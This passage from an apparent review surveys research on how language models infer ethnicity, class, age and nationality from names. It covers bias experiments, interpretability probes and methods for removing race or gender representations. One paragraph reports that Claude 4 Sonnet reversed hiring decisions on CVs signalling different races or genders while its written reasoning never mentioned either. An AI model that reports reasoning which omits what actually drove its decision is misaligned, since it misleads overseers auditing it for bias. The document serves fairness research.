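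The preference for older names is often good inference. One sentence was about someone celebrating a 45th birthday and another about a 20th high school reunion, and neither could describe a person born in the 2010s. Even the sentence about a director managing ten teams, which the paper treats as potentially harmful, implies an adult. Mistral's tendency to choose female names for someone who had a fight with a spouse is harder to defend. An average over all 30 sentences combines both kinds of case.

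Törnberg's list has the same problem. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable as well as Shaniqua, and the White men's include Willard and Ralph as well as Ethan. Because the names suggest different ages within and between the groups, some of the measured gaps could be due to apparent age. The Arab list also contains Rajesh, an Indian name.

Information about migration may explain part of an apparent inconsistency in how GPT-4o-mini ranks students by name. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, collected 900,000 responses from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 about names from nine ethnic groups. When the prompt was in Thai, GPT ranked Chinese students first in maths if their names were in the Latin alphabet, but sixth if the same names were in Thai script. DeepSeek's rankings barely changed. Respelling a name doesn't change a student's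 ability, but a Chinese name in Thai script may suggest that the student lives in Thailand, and Chinese students there may differ from those elsewhere. To rule out this explanation, the prompt would have to state where each student lives.

A name can also become informative because people react to it. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's 2025 paper describes research on American brothers in which a boy named Damarcus scored 1.1 percentiles lower in maths and reading than his brother Dwayne, but 0.75 higher than his brother Da'Quan. Brothers share a family background, and the research linked the differences to teachers' lower expectations. A model that learned this pattern would be using real information, but prejudice would have helped create the pattern.

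### Designs that control for class and age

Researchers can state the person's age, education and parents' occupations, or choose names that match on these. They can also compare names within one ethnic group. If judgements differ as much between Jalen and DaShawn as between Jalen and Ethan, ethnicity is a poor explanation for the difference. Morla and colleagues note that isolating the effect of race would require names with the same perceived status.

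The most informative design varies both the name and whether the text states ethnicity. In an invented example, a model calls 50% of people with White-sounding names self-disciplined and 44% of those with Black-sounding names. When the text says everyone is Black, the figures are 45% and 43%. Stating ethnicity reduces the gap from six points to two. The four points that disappeared probably came from the model's guess about ethnicity, and the remaining two need another explanation, such as a guess about class or age.

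Stating ethnicity may also make a model more cautious, which would shrink the gap for a different reason. An explicit statement is a much stronger cue than a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black for 99.3% of explicit statements but only 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts with names. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a different stated ethnicity and see whether the gap shrinks by a similar amount.

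*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes characteristics, such as wrinkles to indicate age, instead of using names. This avoids having to choose names, but every characteristic has associations of its own. If several different cues for the same group change a judgement in the same way, the group is a more likely cause than any one cue.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used some of these controls to study Chilean surnames, which research on more than four million Santiago residents has linked to class. The study compared ten upper-class surnames with ten common ones, and with ten rare ones to check whether models were responding to status or just to unusual names.

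Eight models first divided 100 probability points among possible schools and universities for each surname. Seven gave high-status options significantly more points for upper-class surnames than for common ones, with Gemini 3.6 Flash giving 62 more. All eight also gave these options more points for upper-class surnames than for rare ones. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Each profile listed four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed between versions.

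The surnames now made almost no difference. For five models, including Gemini, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to the limit to establish equivalence, but none showed a clear advantage for upper-class surnames. Testing for equivalence is important because a non-significant result can also come from too little data.

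Models with stronger associations didn't show reliably larger effects on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores whenever a name was present, including upper-class names, an effect that could be detected only by comparison with nameless profiles.

Abdullah X's study included relevant evidence about the candidates, while Törnberg's texts contained almost none. That may be why names mattered more in Törnberg's study, just as occupations mattered more in *ProText* when pronouns were missing. But Abdullah X's and Törnberg's studies also used different languages and names, and mostly different models. A direct test would gradually add evidence to the same profile and measure how quickly the name's effect fades.

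### Asking a model about its own associations

Another approach is to ask the model whether its associations are stereotypes. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) had 17 models write stories in English, French and Spanish and measured which attributes went together, much as the later *StereoTales* study did. It then described each model's patterns to that same model and asked whether the patterns were harmful stereotypes. The *self-coherency* score is the percentage of its own patterns that the model rates as acceptable.

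Models accepted more than 70% of their own patterns for attributes such as disability and immigration status, but a smaller share for gender, religion and profession. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude, as does *StereoTales*, that models recognise stereotypes when asked directly but still reproduce them in stories.

The test doesn't show which patterns are stereotypes, though. For example, the models consistently made manual workers male, and most manual workers are men. A model might reject this pattern because it's false, because it sounds offensive, or because the model was trained to be careful about gender. The question also combines harm with accuracy, which *StereoTales* had people rate separately. And a model may accept a pattern because of the same error that produced it.

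The model answers by judging a description of a pattern, much as it would judge a pattern in anyone else's stories, without inspecting its own workings. Abdullah X's results show how misleading such answers can be for names. When the prompt allowed them to say that a surname wasn't enough information, four models always did so. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, had given upper-class surnames 41 more points than common ones when it had to answer, so its refusal showed caution about using an association it still had.

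### Who bears the name and what they are like

A model can be right about who bears a name and still attach unsupported traits to that person. Morla and colleagues asked four models about the perceived race and status of names chosen to suggest a particular race. All four models identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while a human panel rated 56% that way. Qwen rated none of those names as lower status.

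These models were equally accurate about race but differed greatly about status, so a model evidently doesn't need a strong association between Black names and low status to get the race right. The test is limited because the names were easy to classify. An association with class might still affect which race a model chooses for ambiguous names.

None of the name experiments shows that models identify groups accurately because they hold stereotypes about the groups' traits. The experiments measure what else a model assumes after seeing a name, and those assumptions could depend on first recognising the group. A bare name also contains no direct evidence of self-discipline or warmth, so beliefs about these traits would help little in classifying it. A stereotype about what group members are called could help, but these experiments don't test for one.

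To show that accuracy depends on trait stereotypes, researchers would have to weaken the stereotypes and see whether the model became worse at identifying groups. Prompts can't do this reliably, because a model may stop expressing an association but still use it. Changing the model's internal states is a more direct approach.

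## What the model's internals and training text can show

Three models could give identical answers for every name in a test but reach them differently. One could have memorized facts about the people, another could have learned how common each name is in each country, and a third could match names to stereotypes. Accuracy can't distinguish these models, and asking them for reasons may not help. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared hiring decisions on CVs that differed only in the race or gender they signalled. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

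Researchers can study a model more directly if its weights are downloadable. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an *internal state*. Researchers can record these numbers, and can also overwrite them or remove part of them to see how the model's answer changes. A few developers also publish their training text, which shows what a model could have learned about a name.

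### Sorting correct answers by route

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it remembers the author or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, by Denitsa Saynova, Lovisa Hagström and colleagues, collects separate examples of each route for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2:

- *Exact recall* covers correct answers about well-known people and things, where neither the name nor the wording suggested the answer.
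- *Heuristics* covers consistent answers about invented names, which the model can't have memorised. For example, GPT-2 XL made the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan.
- *Guesswork* covers answers about obscure subjects that changed when the question was reworded.

Saynova and colleagues then added noise to the model's representation of the name, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the answer's original probability returned. The middle layers at the end of the name mattered most for exact recall, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesswork. For heuristics, no single place stood out.

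A small neural network could use these measurements to distinguish the three routes from one another and from ordinary non-factual text with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For the smaller Llama model, it misclassified 23 of 250 heuristic answers as recall and 17 of 250 recalled answers as heuristics. In principle, a researcher could apply such a network to the names in Inoshita's test.

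The training examples make that risky because the recalled answers concern famous subjects, while the heuristic ones concern invented names, many from a fantasy-name generator. The network may have learned to recognise unfamiliar strings of letters rather than a different route to the answer. The recall set also leaves out everyone whose name suggests the right country, such as Kakuei Tanaka, although such people probably make up much of a nationality test. It would be better to compare famous and obscure people with the same surname.

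Researchers can easily mistake inference for recall. Earlier studies of factual memory relied on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues could check 205 of these for clues in a person's name, and they counted 175 in which the name suggested the answer.

Of the work on internals discussed here, this study comes closest to nationality inference, since its questions include citizenship and birthplace. But it classes every inference from a name as a "shallow" heuristic, so its method can separate recall from inference but can't distinguish knowledge about names from stereotype. An inference based on knowing that Hideyoshi is a Japanese name and one based on a caricature of Japan would both be classed as shallow.

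### A feature that marks known people

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal sign that a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

They searched the internal states with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only for unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

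The features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly every test question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

A researcher could use these features to divide the names in a nationality test by whether the model recognises the person. The researcher would record both features at the end of each name, then compare accuracy between the two groups within each nationality. Suppose the model is right about 92% of the people it recognises and 68% of those it doesn't, while an SVM scores 50% on the unrecognised group. The model's 18-point lead over the SVM would have to come mainly from better information about names. Dasanaike's voters would provide a check, since the features should mark nearly all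 of them as unknown.

The division would still contain errors. A voter who shares Michael Jordan's name would probably count as known. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some facts correctly without having learned about the person, so their "known" examples may include inferences from names. A model may also recognise a footballer but fail to recall his nationality. The method requires access to internal states, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT-4.1-mini, the model in Inoshita's test.

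In Gemma, strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces how much later parts of the model use the name at all. Doing this to suppress recall during a nationality test could therefore also block name-level knowledge. To check, the researcher would need to repeat the test with invented names. If accuracy fell just as much on those, the drop would not be due to lost recall.

### Removing race from hiring decisions

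Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Gemma model write academic introductions as a British or a Chinese author. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal states with 97% accuracy, but the texts showed no significant difference in the style features the researchers measured. The prompts stated the nationality, so the result doesn't bear directly on inference from names.

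Changing the representation is a stronger test. Karvonen and Marks computed the average internal state for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, with race signalled largely by names. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u*, scaled to length one. They then replaced each state *v* with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the state's position along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If White names average 3 on this scale and Black names −1, every state moves to 1. They did the same for gender.

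Before the change, adding realistic company details to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Afterwards, the gaps in the four open models were usually below 1% and never above 2.5%. The change also worked when a CV had no name but mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. So the models seem to represent race internally in partly the same way whether they infer it from a name or a college.

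Karvonen and Marks aimed to make decisions fairer, not to erase the models' concept of race, and they don't report whether the models could still infer race from a name. Testing this before and after the change would be a simple extension.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had two small models decide on invented applicants for university places and jobs, whose names were the main signal of their race. They searched for the part of a model's internal state that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision as if the applicants had swapped names. Copying this part had the same effect as actually swapping the names in 74% to 85% of cases. Averaging it across applicants reduced racial bias in one of the models, Gemma, by 37% to 57%.

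The researchers call this part a "race subspace", but the search selects for anything that reproduces the effect of exchanging names, so the subspace could also include the social class or age that a name suggests. In Gemma it had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, which is large enough to hold such attributes as well as race. The correction also sometimes failed when the researchers changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race. A model may therefore represent race differently when it infers it from a name than when the prompt states it.

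Failing to find a representation is also weak evidence that the model lacks one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions with Black and White names, reports that altering internal states showed an effect of race, but a search with sparse autoencoders found no feature for race. The information may have been spread over many features.

### Does removing a stereotype spare the facts?

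If stereotypes and knowledge were separate inside a model, researchers could remove one and keep the other. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried this with gender. They wanted the model to give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The salesperson laughed because", but still to predict "he" after "The king laughed because".

One method uses 219 professions to measure how strongly each dimension of a model's internal state is linked to stereotyped gender, and pairs such as "king" and "queen" to measure its link to factual gender. It erases the dimensions linked to stereotypes unless their link to factual gender is much stronger. If the two kinds of information occupied entirely separate dimensions, this would leave the information about factual gender intact.

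Across the twelve edited layers of one Llama 2 model, the method removed about 99% of the measured link to stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the link to factual gender. The table shows how much of the original effect of stereotypes and of factual gender on the choice between "he" and "she" remained. Standard erasure is not designed to preserve factual gender.

| Model | Standard: stereotype left | Standard: fact left | Dual: stereotype left | Dual: fact left |
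|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

The dual method preserved more factual gender information in all three models, but it also left more of the stereotype. In Llama 3 8B, the increase was larger for the stereotype than for the facts. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from a weaker intervention overall.

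First names would be harder to sort into fact and stereotype than professions or words like "king". A king is male by definition, and Limisiewicz and colleagues treat the gender associations of professions as stereotypes whether or not they match the workforce. But Maria is a female name only because nearly everyone with that name is female, so a researcher would need population records to decide which name associations to keep.

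### Why shared representations don't settle the matter

Other studies have found that models closely link information about groups to harmful associations. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), by Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace, describes a feature that is active for Black patients and for gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Strengthening it made a model describe a patient as African American when the notes gave no race, and changed its prediction of whether the patient would become violent.

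Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, listed the words that individual neurons make more likely in three open models. One Llama neuron promoted the surnames Li, Huang and Wang, and a Qwen neuron promoted Nguyen alongside "Vietnam". Another Qwen neuron promoted both "African" and "slavery". The surname lists look like knowledge of names, but word lists alone can't show whether an association such as "African" with "slavery" is demeaning or historical.

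Hu and colleagues also changed some of these neurons while the models inferred patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned a language or country. Llama had labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, and reversing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of the targeted errors. But the reported corrections are for patients the model had mislabelled, so a change that simply blocked the answer "Asian" would also look successful. The experiment needs Asian patients as a control. To test inference from names, it would also need notes that mention names instead of languages and countries.

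Suppose removing a model's representation of ethnicity makes the model worse at inferring ethnicity from names and also stops it from linking some names to low status. This result would not show whether the model used the stereotype about status to identify the group, or identified the group accurately and then added the stereotype. In the second case, both steps need a representation of ethnicity, so removing it would disrupt both.

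A model could store which groups bear a name separately from any traits and still exaggerate a group's share of the name's bearers. Separate representations therefore wouldn't prove that the model's knowledge is accurate.

A more useful experiment would remove only the model's link between a group and a trait, such as low status, and leave its representation of ethnicity intact. If the model then stopped mentioning the trait but still identified the group from names just as accurately, the stereotype would not be necessary for identifying the group. If accuracy fell, the intervention might have damaged the model. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much damage to expect.

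### Counting names in the training text

When a model's training text is public, researchers can check what it contains about a name. Infini-gram counts how often words and phrases appear in collections of trillions of word fragments. OLMoTrace works with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and finds passages in the training text that match a model's output word for word.

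A researcher could count how often a surname appears near each nationality in the training text, then compare the resulting shares with a population register and the model's estimates. Suppose the register lists 60% of people with a surname as French, the surname appears with "French" in 75% of the training passages that give a nationality, and the model estimates 90%. The text then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point exaggeration. The other 15 must come from the training process, the prompt or evidence that the count missed.

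Counts of how often a name appears near a nationality can mislead. *Jordan* and *Chad* are both first names and countries. A sentence in which Li Wei meets the French president puts a Chinese name next to "French". Newspapers often mention a person's nationality only when it is foreign to their readers, so the text may underreport the most common case, in which the person and the readers share a nationality. One celebrity can also supply most of the mentions of a name, so researchers should count people as well as passages. Passages that all concern the same footballer mainly help a model recall that player, whereas a model can learn what a name generally indicates from passages about thousands of different people.

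A training passage that OLMoTrace matches to an output may not have caused it, because the model could have learned the same association from thousands of differently worded passages. Researchers could test for a cause by training two small models on text that differs only in how often a name appears with each nationality.

Even careful counts of co-occurrence need to be compared with population records, because the study of word vectors found that a program can learn both real frequencies and prejudices from words that appear together. A model can learn the true share of people named Garcia who are Hispanic from how often "Garcia" appears near "Hispanic", but it can also learn an exaggerated link between Hispanic people and poverty or crime if articles about them focus on those subjects.

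### Associations that don't support reasoning

A model may also learn that words go together without learning the fact that connects them. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten ways. The other only implied it, for example by giving several cities a colour and then stating the colour of Andoria's capital.

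Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly whether it was trained on direct statements of facts or on text that only implied them. After training on direct statements, it correctly answered 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. After training on implied facts, it scored 98.8% and 92.5%. Models trained on direct statements were also about as likely to put "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is *not*" as after the same words without "not", so they had learned to associate the words but not how they were related.

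A similar test for names would ask the model to use an association in several ways. If it links Kim with Korea, it should also be able to pick the surname most likely to be Korean from a list and infer which language the grandparents of someone named Kim probably spoke. A model that can answer only the direct question has shallower knowledge, but its association could still be accurate, so failing the test wouldn't make the association a stereotype.

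The result may not extend to names. Zhang and colleagues gave already trained models a few dozen new facts, while a common surname appears in many contexts during pre-training. The share of Kims who are Korean is also a frequency, unlike the name of a capital city, so word counts are closer to the fact a model needs. Associations that failed to support reasoning depended mainly on the middle layers, where Saynova and colleagues also found the clearest sign of recall, so location alone doesn't distinguish these associations from recalled facts.

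### Knowing the figure and not using it

A model may have good information and still answer by a simpler rule. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models for numbers such as the lengths of rivers, then asked which of two rivers was longer. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers, which would have given the right answer more often.

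The order of the options, their popularity, and whether their names tended to occur with words such as "longest" all influenced the choices. These cues often point to the right answer, since the tallest mountain is also famous for being tall. The researchers therefore selected questions in which each cue was right half the time and every combination of cues was equally common. Order had the largest effect, nearly doubling one small model's chance of a correct answer. Larger models relied more on their own numbers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size do so.

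The same design would suit names. If a model estimated that 20% of people named Lee in Florida are Asian but labelled nearly all of them Asian without further evidence, its labels would not be based on its estimate. To find out what they were based on, researchers should choose names that separate the recorded share from popular belief, the nationality of the most famous bearer and the counts in the training text. Lehmann and colleagues warn that balancing the known cues doesn't rule out others. For names, these would include spelling, which is hard to vary independently because it often makes a name recognisably Korean or Polish.
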